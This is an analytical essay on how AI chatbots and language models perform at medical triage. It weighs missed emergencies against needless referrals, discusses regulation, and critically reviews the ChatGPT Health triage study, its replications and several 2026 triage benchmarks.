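The correlation is much weaker evidence than 0.92 makes it sound. It rests on 37 deaths, and four of the ten rates rest on one or two. The figures for Cu Chi don't even agree with each other: the table counts one death among three critically injured survivors, while Frykberg's text has three survivors dying. If all three were critically injured, the correlation falls to 0.63. (Buenos Aires has an error too. Its counts imply 77% over-triage, and correcting that alone would raise the correlation slightly.)

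Something other than over-triage may have caused some of the deaths. In Beirut, six of the seven deaths were among victims whom rescuers reached and treated more than six hours after the blast, and snipers had hampered the rescue. Frykberg says that Beirut and Cu Chi had so little medical care nearby that everyone had to be evacuated, which made over-triage unavoidable. Isolation can't fully explain the correlation, since it is still 0.90 across the other eight incidents. But a bomb that brings down a building also causes worse injuries and more confusion, which could raise both over-triage and the death rate.

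The Old Bailey is the hardest case for Frykberg's explanation. Its 79% over-triage rate represents 15 people, and it is hard to believe that 15 extra patients overwhelmed the hospitals of central London. An over-triage rate can be high simply because few people were critically injured, but the load on a hospital depends on how many patients arrive and how many it can treat.

Frykberg also cites a computer simulation by Hirshberg and colleagues in which cutting over-triage from 50% to 25% did not improve outcomes. Over-triage could plausibly cause deaths, and probably does when arrivals far exceed capacity, but we can't tell from these data how many. The weak correlation doesn't undermine his practical advice to set up a second triage point between the scene and the hospital, so that someone checks the first decision before a patient takes a bed.

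### What changes when beds run out

The weight given to a missed emergency relative to a needless referral has to change with capacity, because a patient who takes the last bed delays the next patient who needs it. If a service treats a missed emergency as 20 times as bad as a needless referral when beds are free, it should refer anyone whose risk of an emergency is above 1/21, or 4.8%.

Now suppose the department is full, one in ten of the people waiting has an emergency, and the delay does each of them a quarter of the harm of a missed emergency, or 5 units. Each new arrival then does somebody else 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 units of harm on average. This adds 0.5 to the harm of a false alarm and, because arrivals who really are ill cause the same delay, takes 0.5 off the benefit of a correct referral. The ratio drops from 20 to 13 (19.5 divided by 1.5), and the threshold rises to 7.1%.

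In a disaster, perhaps four in ten of those waiting have an emergency, and delaying their care does half the harm of missing the emergency. Each arrival now does 4 units of harm to the others, so the ratio falls to 3.2 and the threshold rises to 24%. Missed emergencies matter as much as before, but sending in one patient can also delay care for another who has an emergency.

Long waits seem to kill people on ordinary days too. Jones, Moulton and colleagues (2022), in *Association between delays to patient admission from the emergency department and all-cause 30-day mortality*, studied more than five million patients admitted through English emergency departments. They estimated one extra death for every 82 patients who were moved to a ward more than six to eight hours after arrival, and mortality rose steadily with the length of the delay. This is also a correlation, though a far better supported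 one than Frykberg's.

But those patients were waiting for a ward bed, and a well person whom a chatbot sends in needlessly seldom takes one. *The Effect of Low-Complexity Patients on Emergency Department Waiting Times* (Schull, Kiss and Szalai, 2007) gives a more relevant estimate, from Ontario. Every ten extra patients with simple problems in an eight-hour period was associated with sicker patients waiting about two minutes longer to see a doctor and staying about five minutes longer in total. If that holds elsewhere, one person who is sent in needlessly, waits and goes home does very little harm to others.

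A false alarm probably does more harm when it gets priority. A person with indigestion in the waiting room has almost no effect on other patients, but the same person in a resuscitation bay may be keeping someone else out of it. False alarms that lead to scans and overnight observation also use scarce resources. So over-triage by a hospital's own system may be worse, per patient, than over-triage by a chatbot.

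*Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026) projected that AI-assisted triage might lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false escalations per 10,000 emergency visits. At worst, that is ten more false escalations for each additional critical illness caught. This is worthwhile if a missed critical illness counts as 20 times as bad as a false escalation, but it could do more harm than good at the disaster ratio of 3.2. The figures are projections from assumed thresholds, and the review asserts that over-triage worsens crowding without measuring it.

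### The patient's side of a false alarm

Over-triage also burdens the patient. According to the Peterson-KFF Health System Tracker, which follows American health spending, the average emergency visit in 2019 cost about $2,450 for people with insurance from a large employer, of which the patient paid about $650. Somebody without insurance could face the whole bill. Patients can also lose wages and undergo tests that carry their own risks. The journey may be easy in a city but take most of a day from a remote village.

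These costs vary too much between people for a single ratio to reflect. They also change behaviour. A patient who got a large bill for a false alarm may hesitate to seek care the next time, when the chest pain is an emergency. Leaving the bill out of triage decisions is therefore not necessarily the cautious choice for that patient.

### Who should set the ratio?

Yamin and colleagues argue that no cost ratio is correct for everyone. A crowded city hospital, a remote clinic, an anxious parent and a public payer could each reasonably want a different one. This seems right, but somebody still has to choose the ratio, and anyone who might do so sees only some of the consequences.

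Patients have the strongest claim to decide, since they suffer the missed emergencies and pay the bills. But they don't see who else is waiting, and the evidence on what they want is mixed. *Patients' & Healthcare Professionals' Values Regarding True- & False-Positive Diagnosis* (Boone et al., 2013) asked 75 patients and 50 health professionals how many false alarms they would accept from a bowel cancer scan. To raise sensitivity by 10 percentage points, patients would typically let the false-alarm rate rise by 85 points and professionals by 25. At the low cancer rate the study assumed, patients would accept about 4,250 false alarms per extra cancer found, and professionals about 1,250.

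Both numbers are very large, and people probably weren't thinking of thousands of needless follow-up tests when they answered. Cancer screening also differs from triage. Still, the professionals were clearly less willing than the patients to accept false alarms in exchange for detecting more cancers.

Patients who face a real decision can lean the other way. In *Shared decision making in patients with low risk chest pain* (2016), Hess and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 898 people in American emergency departments whose doctors were considering keeping them for heart tests. Half saw a chart of their own risk of a heart attack or similar event in the next 45 days, and discussed it with the doctor. In that group 37% stayed for observation and testing, compared with 52% of those who had usual care. So patients who knew their risk was low, and knew what the tests involved, ended up with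 less caution than doctors normally apply. (The doctors saw the chart too, so the change wasn't the patients' alone.)

The two studies are compatible. People will accept almost any burden to avoid a missed cancer when asked in the abstract, but may not when they have been told their risk and face a night in hospital. A service that wants to use patients' preferences should ask about realistic risks and include the burden and expense of the visit.

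Clinicians know the case, but they are rarely held responsible for a needless test as they are for a missed emergency, which gives them a reason to be more cautious than their patients would choose. Of these parties, only the hospital knows how many beds it has. A payer sees the total cost of false alarms, but it saves money when people stay at home, so it would be hard to trust if it set the ratio privately. A regulator or professional body can set a public limit and check compliance, as trauma care has tried to do, but it can't adjust the limit on a busy night.

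That leaves the developer, who currently sets the ratio by default. Yamin and colleagues found that the balance implicit in language models' advice varied between models and with how much reasoning a model did, so a hospital that switches models may change its triage policy without noticing. Developers also know the least about local costs, and their incentives are mixed because missed emergencies attract bad press, but a chatbot that sends everyone to hospital loses users.

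Splitting the decision among several parties looks more sensible than giving it to one. A public body could set the maximum rate of under-triage, a hospital could move the threshold within that limit as its beds fill, and patients could decide whether to go once they know the risk. The developer would make the threshold adjustable and publish the error rates at each setting. This works less well for a general chatbot, because it isn't tied to a particular hospital and usually can't tell whether the nearest emergency department is full.

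### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act lists "emergency healthcare patient triage systems" among its high-risk uses, along with systems that sort emergency calls or set priorities for dispatching ambulances. The duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that year moved the date to 2 December 2027.

From then on, a provider will have to run a risk management process, design the system so that people can oversee it, and state its accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a maximum rate of under-triage or require a cost ratio. A provider could declare an overall accuracy figure, which doesn't show how many errors were under-triage and how many were over-triage. The listing also depends on a system's intended use, so a general chatbot that people ask about chest pain may fall outside it.

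In the United States, regulation of triage software depends on whether it counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can independently review the basis for its advice. The Food and Drug Administration's January 2026 revision of its guidance on clinical decision support keeps software for time-critical decisions outside that exemption, because clinicians making those decisions don't have time for the review. Software that advises patients directly doesn't qualify for the exemption.

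A device maker may have to show the agency that its product is safe and effective, which for a triage product would normally mean reporting sensitivity and specificity. The guidance doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other. A company could satisfy both European and American rules without writing down how many needless hospital visits it considers equal to one missed emergency.

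## Did ChatGPT Health miss half of all emergencies?

If a company hasn't written down how it weighs the two errors, outsiders can only find out by testing its product. Researchers at Mount Sinai, a hospital group and medical school in New York, began testing ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's chatbot for health questions, two days after its launch on 7 January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi et al., 2026) reported that the chatbot under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies. The press covered this result in articles such as Pulse's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*.

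ChatGPT Health did miss about half of the emergencies in the test (33 of 64 answers), but those answers covered only two illnesses, and 28 of the misses were about one of them. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how often it misses emergencies in general.

### How the test worked

The team wrote 60 vignettes (short written patient cases), two for each of 30 clinical scenarios from 21 areas of medicine. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as blood results, pulse and examination findings.

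The team then made 16 variants of each vignette by changing four details: the patient's race (Black or White), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether a friend or relative had played the symptoms down, and whether a barrier such as a lack of insurance or transport made care hard to reach. Five team members entered the resulting 960 prompts on the ChatGPT Health website between 9 and 11 January, each in a new conversation. Their log lists the underlying model as GPT-5-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, with reasoning turned on.

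Every prompt required ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message, explain its answer in at most 150 words, state its confidence and choose one letter on the advice scale, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It had to choose a letter even if it would normally have asked a question first.

Three physicians, all of them authors of the paper, set the reference standard. They worked separately from published guidelines and agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. For 30 vignettes they settled on one correct level. For the other 30 they accepted either of two neighbouring levels. The headline figures come only from the vignettes with one correct level:

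| Correct level | Scenarios | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: monitor at home | 4 | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| B: doctor within weeks | 4 | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: doctor within 24–48 hours | 5 | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 2 | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Of these 480 answers, 9.0% under-triaged the case and 24.8% over-triaged it. So Pulse was wrong to write that ChatGPT under-triaged more than half of the cases it was given.

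The 64.8% over-triage rate among home-care patients is probably less serious than it sounds. Healthcare Brew (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health sent none of them to the emergency department and instead suggested things like a doctor's appointment. Judging from the supplement's breakdown by specialty, the most over-triaged of the four scenarios was rectal bleeding in a young adult, with 31 of 32 answers too urgent. The physicians thought home monitoring was enough, but another doctor might reasonably want to see that patient. Adding normal findings to the symptoms reduced over-triage from 95.3% of home-care answers to 34.4%.

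ChatGPT Health did send some people to the emergency department needlessly. The only level above C is D, so the 21.9% in the third row is 35 answers that sent patients to the emergency department when they could have waited a day or two. In the same specialty breakdown, 22 of the 35 were about Bell's palsy, a sudden weakness on one side of the face that can look like a stroke. If Healthcare Brew is right about the home-care patients, ChatGPT Health's operating point on these cases was a sensitivity of 48% with a false-alarm rate of 8% or 9%.

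### Two illnesses

During peer review the team tested four more emergencies, which brought the number of conditions to six. ChatGPT Health handled the new ones perfectly:

| Condition | Missed, with measurements | Missed, symptoms only | Missed in total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asthma attack | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
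| Anaphylaxis (severe allergic reaction) | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Bacterial meningitis | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |
| Torn aorta | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 32 |

The asthma patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, and four uses of an inhaler had helped only partly. In the version with measurements, the patient's oxygen was 93–94%, they could blow out air at only about 60% of their personal best, and their blood carbon dioxide was slightly raised. Someone who is breathing fast should have low carbon dioxide, so a raised level suggests they are tiring. At least one of ChatGPT Health's explanations included this point, but then cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

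In diabetic ketoacidosis, a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic. The patient in this case was 23, had type 1 diabetes and felt thirsty and slightly sick. Without blood results, ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department all 16 times. All five misses came from the version with blood results. In one, it correctly suggested "early or mild" ketoacidosis but still advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. In others, it treated the patient's normal potassium and kidney function as reassuring.

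In all 33 misses, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It never told these patients to stay at home or book a routine appointment, although Pulse's article suggests it did.

The team gives two possible explanations for the missed emergencies. The first, proposed by one of the journal's reviewers, is that ChatGPT Health tends to choose the middle of the scale because very mild and very severe cases are rare in its training data. But it got stroke and anaphylaxis right every time, and both are at least as extreme as an asthma attack. The second is that the model recognises classic emergencies but fails when the danger lies in how an illness will develop. This fits the asthma case better, but it is based on only two illnesses, and the symptoms-only diabetic patient is a counterexample.

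Pooling all six conditions gives 33 misses in 192 answers, or 17%. That isn't the true rate either, because the team deliberately chose textbook cases for the four extra conditions and tested them on 27 January, when OpenAI might already have changed the model. The figure also depends on the mix of cases, and would rise with more asthma or fall with more strokes.

The scoring may also have hidden some misses. In 12 scenarios, including suspected appendicitis, internal bleeding and a blood clot in the leg, the physicians accepted either C or D, so telling those patients to wait a day or two counted as correct. ChatGPT Health stayed within the accepted range in 99.5% of these 384 answers, but that score doesn't show how often it sent patients to hospital.

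### When a relative plays the symptoms down

Of the four details the team varied, only reassurance from a friend or relative had a clear effect, and only in cases where the physicians had accepted two triage levels. Among those, ChatGPT Health's advice differed from its baseline answer in 8 of 240 cases without the reassurance (3.3%) and 32 of 240 with it (13.3%).

This shows that an irrelevant remark can change the advice, but not that it makes ChatGPT Health miss emergencies. Of the 40 changes, 21 were towards less urgent care and 19 towards more urgent care, and nearly all the answers stayed within the range the physicians accepted. In cases where the only correct level was C or D, under-triage was slightly less common with the reassurance (15 of 112) than without it (20 of 112), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

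Claude Opus 4.6 may be more easily swayed by a reassuring remark than ChatGPT Health is. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave it the diabetic case without measurements, using the original prompt. It recommended emergency care in all eight variants without a reassuring remark, but in only one of the eight with one. The sample is small, but the result is much more worrying than the one for ChatGPT Health because this patient had a clear emergency.

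The test found no significant effect of race, gender or barriers to care, but it was too small to rule one out. ChatGPT Health under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 answers and White patients in 16 of 112, and the margin of error is wide enough to include a large difference in either direction.

### The crisis banner

ChatGPT Health can also show a "Help is available" banner with the number of a suicide crisis line. The team tested it on seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, and it appeared in 41 of 224 answers. For one patient who had thought of a method, the banner appeared all 16 times when the vignette contained only symptoms, and never when it also contained normal test results.

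In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts look more erratic than inverted. The alert banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers (17%) for patients who were actively suicidal and had thought of a method, 23 of 96 (24%) for those who were actively suicidal without a method, and 2 of 32 (6%) for a patient with only passive thoughts of death. All 16 banners in the first group came from one scenario, and all 23 in the second came from another. The results are still worrying, because five of the six scenarios about active suicidal thoughts had no banner in at least half of their answers.

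### What the reviewers and OpenAI objected to

The journal's reviewers had already noticed most of the weaknesses in the headline figure. In the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper, one reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the unnatural prompts and the forced choice of a letter. The same reviewer later pointed out that the 960 answers represented less testing than the number suggests, because the 16 variants hardly changed the advice and most of them nearly repeated the same question. The team agreed, added a sentence saying that nobody knew whether the failure extended to other illnesses, and narrowed the paper's title, which had originally referred to "under-triage in consumer-facing artificial intelligence".

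Another reviewer argued that people with an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than to ask a chatbot. The team replied that HealthBench, OpenAI's own test of health answers, includes emergency referrals, so the company evidently expects some users to have emergencies. That seems a good answer, and a person with worsening asthma may not know it is an emergency.

The team was less convincing about the prompt. It tried no other wordings, and defended requiring a letter answer as a way to make the scoring reproducible. It also argued that real users give less complete information, and that "performance with incomplete consumer inputs is unlikely to be superior". But in the team's own data, ChatGPT Health did better on the diabetic emergency when it had less information. Real users can also answer follow-up questions, which the prompt did not allow ChatGPT Health to ask.

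The reviewers also asked whether ChatGPT Health's stated confidence could be used to spot its mistakes. Its confidence averaged 79.3% for correct answers and 76.1% for wrong ones. After the team adjusted for how hard each vignette was, confidence no longer predicted which answers were right.

OpenAI made a similar complaint about the prompts. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the test's design was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Gizmodo, the company said that in real use, users and the chatbot both often have follow-up questions that can change the assessment of risk. The objection is reasonable, but it isn't evidence that ChatGPT Health does well in real conversations.

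### What happened when others repeated it

David Fraile Navarro, Farah Magrabi and Enrico Coiera first answered the Mount Sinai paper in March 2026. In the title of their paper, they blamed the format of the test, "not model capability". They tested five models on 17 scenarios of their own, written with help from other language models. The models chose the right triage level 6.4 percentage points more often when they could answer patient-style messages in their own words.

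Their most striking result came from an asthma case run 25 times in each format. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times when it had to choose a letter and all 25 times when it could answer freely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 to 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats. If the same gap had appeared in the Mount Sinai cases, having to choose a letter could have explained most of ChatGPT Health's misses.

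It didn't hold up. For the October 2026 version, which added Jialei Sheng as a fourth author, the team ran Mount Sinai's own 60 vignettes through six models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They used both the original prompt and a rewrite in a patient's own words that kept all the facts. The table shows how often the models sent the four emergency vignettes to the emergency department. Two language models judged the free-text answers, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

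| Emergency vignette | Original prompt, one letter | Patient's words, free text | Patient's words, one letter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage | 17% | 50% | 21% |

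Now the free-text answers looked worst, and the answers forced into a letter looked much safer. Keeping Mount Sinai's wording but removing the instructions about the answer gave 35%. Across all 60 vignettes, accuracy varied far less between formats, from 78.7% to 84.4%. Fraile Navarro and colleagues withdrew their general claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage, and changed "not model capability" in their paper's title to "not only model capability".

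The judges scored every miss in the 50% as C, which means seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. But the answers about the diabetic patient without measurements typically said that this looked like ketoacidosis and that the patient should check their glucose and ketones now, be seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them. The asthma answers advised being seen within hours, at an urgent care clinic or an emergency department. Mount Sinai's scale has no level for "today", and the judges had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they put this advice in the slower category.

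That plan seems good for the diabetic patient. Someone with type 1 diabetes usually has a glucose meter, and the plan covers the case where they don't. But it depends much more than "go to the emergency department now" on the patient reading to the end and doing what it says. A clinician rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, but the clinician was one of the paper's authors, and no patient acted on any of the advice.

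The same clinician disagreed with some of Mount Sinai's reference levels. On 15 contested answers, the clinician's preferred level fell within the original range less than half the time. The clinician also didn't think the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department, and 28 of ChatGPT Health's 33 misses count as misses only if the patient did. That is debatable from symptoms alone, but Mount Sinai's physicians have the better case when the patient has low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, and all six models agreed with the physicians when required to choose a letter.

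The replication by Fraile Navarro and colleagues can't settle whether ChatGPT Health was worse than the other models. It ran only the plainest of the 16 variants, with no reassuring relative and no barrier to care. On that variant, ChatGPT Health did about as well as the other six models, missing 1 of the 4 emergency vignettes. But in 13 of the 15 other variants, which the replication didn't run, ChatGPT Health missed the asthma case that included measurements. GPT-5-mini may have been a weaker model, and the replication tested models directly, without whatever instructions OpenAI adds in ChatGPT Health.

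It also can't separate differences in the advice from differences in the scoring, because the models wrote a new answer in each format. Some of the gap between 21% and 50% may come from different advice, and some from judges turning a paragraph into a letter. A figure that can more than double when the answer format changes is a poor estimate of how many emergencies a chatbot misses.

### Does the model know that the case is urgent?

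A model could under-triage because it didn't recognise the danger, or because it recognised it but chose the wrong answer letter. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) tried to distinguish these causes by examining three small models whose internals are public: two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens and computes a set of internal numbers for each. The team trained a simple classifier to predict from those numbers whether emergency care was an acceptable answer for the case. Its AUROC was between 0.95 and 1.00 on the numbers from the patient's description. On the numbers from the last token before the answer letter, the AUROC was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53 for Qwen, hardly better than guessing. Internal features that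 respond to medical content were active while the models processed the case but inactive at that last token. In both Gemma models, features tied mainly to the answer instructions accounted for over 91% of the measured direct influence on the letter.

The AUROC fell just as far before free-text answers as before multiple-choice ones, to 0.88, 0.80 and 0.49, so the drop can't by itself explain a difference between the formats. Perhaps a model can draw on the case again while writing a paragraph, but not when it must start with a letter. The study didn't test this.

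The values near 1.00 are probably inflated too. Most scenarios appear twice among the 60 vignettes, once with measurements and once without, and the team held out only one vignette at a time, so the classifier had usually trained on a near-copy of its test case.

The format affected the three models differently. Free text raised the smaller Gemma's accuracy from 55.0% to 71.7% and lowered the larger one's from 81.7% to 71.7%. Qwen also did slightly worse in free text, though that may be chance. For the smaller Gemma, shuffling which letter stood for which level raised its multiple-choice accuracy to 69.8%, so the original letter assignment caused much of its difficulty with that format. When the team altered the internal features most associated with the format, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. These features may accompany the errors without causing them.

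### Newer models

OpenAI has changed its models since January. *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 18 June 2026) reports that GPT-5.5 Instant is better at recognising when someone may need urgent care and at asking for relevant context. Those are the two abilities most in dispute here, but the claim comes from OpenAI's own evaluations, not a repeat of the Mount Sinai test. The models in the October replication are also several versions old now.

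Mount Sinai plans to test later versions of ChatGPT Health. Rerunning the same 60 vignettes would be easy because the team has released them with the original answers. But that release also means a newer model may have seen them in training, which would make a perfect score on the asthma case less impressive than it would have been in January.

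## Which way do language models err when nobody states the costs?

The ChatGPT Health test covered one product and very few emergencies. Larger benchmarks from 2026 compare many models and report both under-triage and over-triage. Most models err towards too much urgency when they must pick a level from a list, but the balance can reverse when they answer in their own words.

### AcuityBench

Linzmayer and colleagues built AcuityBench from five public collections. Of its 914 cases, 369 are chatbot conversations from OpenAI's HealthBench, 362 are posts from a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice, and the rest are vignettes and invented messages to a clinic. Five emergency physicians rated each of 667 cases to set the reference standard, and the other 247 kept the urgency levels from their original collections. In April 2026, the team ran 12 models on the 527 cases with one clearly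 right level. Each model answered every case five times, and the team scored its most common answer.

| Model | Chose a letter: too urgent | Chose a letter: not urgent enough | Own words: too urgent | Own words: not urgent enough |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5-mini | 5.5% | 16.5% | 3.6% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 2.5% | 25.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 14.2% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 17.8% |
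| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.2% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.3% | 15.4% | 2.5% | 35.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 17.9% | 11.5% | 4.7% | 23.8% |

Half of these cases are emergencies, which no model can over-triage, so the average over-triage rate of 17.9% understates the models' tendency to over-triage when they answer by choosing a letter. They over-triaged about 36% of the cases where over-triage was possible and under-triaged about 13% of the cases where under-triage was possible.

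The models' error rates vary widely, both for patients who could stay at home and for emergencies. GPT-5-mini misjudged about 13% of the first group, while Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model from Meta, misjudged about 84%. Gemini 2.5 Pro missed 2 of the 262 emergencies, and the small open model Qwen 2.5 7B missed about a third. Llama 3.3 70B did badly with both groups because it told most patients to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, whatever was wrong with them.

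Among the better models, fewer errors of one kind mostly meant more of the other. Only GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are worth considering on these figures, because each of the other nine made at least as many of both errors as one of those three. Switching from Claude Opus 4.7 to Gemini 2.5 Pro avoids 4.6 under-triage errors per 100 cases and adds 10.5 over-triage errors, or 2.3 for each one avoided. So Gemini 2.5 Pro is the better choice for anyone who considers under-triage more than 2.3 times as bad. GPT-5-mini, the model listed in the log of the ChatGPT Health test, is the best of the three only for someone who considers over-triage more than four times as bad as under-triage, which hardly anyone does. (This treats all errors in one direction alike, whatever the level, and a set with fewer emergencies would give different ratios.)

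The same leanings appear in 170 further cases where the physicians accepted either of two neighbouring levels. When their answers were acceptable, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the more urgent level 74.5% of the time and GPT-5-mini did so 37.2% of the time.

All 12 models over-triaged less and under-triaged more when allowed to answer in their own words. In one common kind of miss, the answer to an emergency began with advice to call a doctor or go to an urgent care clinic, and listed the reasons to go to the emergency department only further down. GPT-4.1 judged how urgent each answer's main recommendation was. It agreed with one human reader on 75% of a sample and with another on 84%, while the two readers agreed with each other on 73%, so grading errors probably don't explain the shift. But nobody tested how a frightened patient would interpret such an answer.

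### Cases where physicians disagree

AcuityBench also includes 217 cases on which the physicians' ratings were widely spread. A model that recognised this uncertainty might vary its answers too. AcuityBench pooled up to 15 answers per case from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More than half of the pooled answers gave the same urgency level in 91.2% of the cases, compared with 8.3% for the physicians' ratings. The pooled answers were also more urgent than the physicians' ratings, by about a third of a level on average.

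This comparison is a little biased against the models. Five physicians have different habits, whereas asking one model five times is more like asking the same physician five times. A model could give the same answer each time despite high uncertainty, if its most likely answer never changes.

A smaller test suggests that GPT-5.4 could at least identify what made a case hard. The team showed it the physicians' ratings and asked it to explain why they disagreed. An independent emergency physician reviewed 20 of the most disputed cases and rated every explanation at least 4 out of 5, but agreed with the model's triage level in only 10. One patient had unequal pupils after a head injury. The physician and GPT-5.4 both focused on whether the pupils had always been unequal, but they differed on how much risk to accept. The physician would have sent the patient to the emergency department, while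 GPT-5.4 would have kept them at home.

### Fifteen chatbots and psychiatric emergencies

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) found much stronger over-triage. Two psychiatrists chose 28 combinations of illness and risk, such as depression with a risk to dependent children. For each combination, GPT-5.4 wrote one case at each of four urgency levels, and one of the psychiatrists checked all 112 cases. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each case into a long message from the patient or a relative. The urgency levels resemble AcuityBench's, except that level B means an assessment within a week.

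In 1,674 answers, the chatbots over-triaged 763 times and under-triaged 23 times. They missed 5.5% of the emergencies. They also sent between 16% and 19% of the other patients to emergency care, though most of those patients could have waited a day or two. They got only 19.6% of level B answers right, and four chatbots got every level B case wrong.

Some of that over-triage comes from the reference standard. The intended level of each case was the one GPT-5.4 was instructed to write, and 50 clinicians who rated the cases independently often placed them higher. On cases where at least three quarters of the clinicians agreed, over-triage was 36.1% against the intended levels and 23.1% against the clinicians' levels. Measured against the clinicians' levels, these cases had 214 over-triage errors and 37 under-triage errors, a ratio of about 6 to 1, compared with 33 to 1 in the headline result.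 The clinicians' ratings may not be definitive either, since only one clinician was recorded as a psychiatrist and the specialty of 38 was unknown or unspecific.

### Similar rankings, different boundaries

Poor discrimination or thresholds that are too low could cause this over-triage. With four levels, each chatbot in effect gives every patient a hidden urgency score and uses three cut-offs to turn that score into a letter. Two chatbots could therefore rank the patients in the same order and still disagree about most of the letters.

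Weilnhammer and colleagues first measured how well each chatbot's answers followed the intended order of the cases, using Kendall's tau (1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation). Tau was between 0.79 and 0.87 for every chatbot, although accuracy ranged from 42% to 72%. Chatbots with a higher tau weren't reliably more accurate. Next they fitted a statistical model of the hidden scores. The model fit much better when each chatbot had its own cut-offs, but also letting the chatbots differ in how strongly their scores rose with true urgency made no clear difference.

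If the boundaries are the problem, moving them should help. For each chatbot, the team looked for the relabelling of its answers that gave the highest accuracy without changing their order. For example, if most of the patients a chatbot puts in C belong in B, every C becomes a B. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the patients' messages for the same cases, and the team applied the relabelling to the chatbots' new answers. Average accuracy rose from 51.4% to 68.2%, and none of the 13 chatbots still available missed more emergencies.

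This is good evidence that much of the over-triage comes from the boundaries, but the relabelling was fitted to those 112 cases and might work less well on new ones. The team also chose it to maximise accuracy, so a service that considers a missed emergency ten times as bad as a needless referral might prefer some of the original, more cautious answers.

The 23 missed emergencies look less like a boundary problem. Seventeen involved patients whose mental state was collapsing. The most frequently missed patient had severe panic disorder, had barely eaten for five days and couldn't stay safe alone. Seven chatbots, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, chose an assessment within 24–48 hours, typically because the patient had no suicidal plan or psychosis. They seem to give too little weight to a person's inability to look after themselves, and lowering the threshold for every patient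 would be an expensive way to correct that. (Two models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Maverick, account for 14 of the misses.)

### A safety score that hides missed emergencies

In Nigerian primary care, a needless referral can send a patient on a long journey and take up a bed at an overstretched hospital. Gabriel and Olawuyi, who work for a company that sells triage software there, based IyawoBench's 200 invented cases on statistics from 1,200 visits to 19 health centres. All the patients have a fever, from causes such as malaria, pneumonia or meningitis. Half the cases are emergencies. The correct decision for each case comes from World Health Organization, Nigerian and other guidelines.

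The first version of IyawoBench counted any answer to an emergency as safe except treating the patient on site, so "refer today" passed. The second version adds a strict score that accepts only "refer now". The table gives both scores, and its last two columns are calculated from the published results for all 200 cases.

| Model | Lenient score | Strict score | Mild cases kept on site | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
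| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 100% | 52.5% | 35.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 77.5% | 21.5% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 23% | 95.0% | 1.0% | 53.0% |

A health ministry that looked only at the lenient score and the mild cases would choose Llama 3.1 8B, which appears perfectly safe and makes the fewest needless referrals. But the model ranks last by a wide margin on the strict score because it downgraded most emergencies to "refer today", and a delay of hours could be fatal for a child with meningitis.

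The lenient score is far too forgiving as a general measure of safety. It would give a perfect score to ChatGPT Health on its 64 emergency answers and to all 15 psychiatric chatbots, because they recommended an appointment within 24–48 hours for every emergency they missed. The score makes some sense where transport to the hospital leaves once a day, because a patient told to go "today" may take the same vehicle as one told to go "now".

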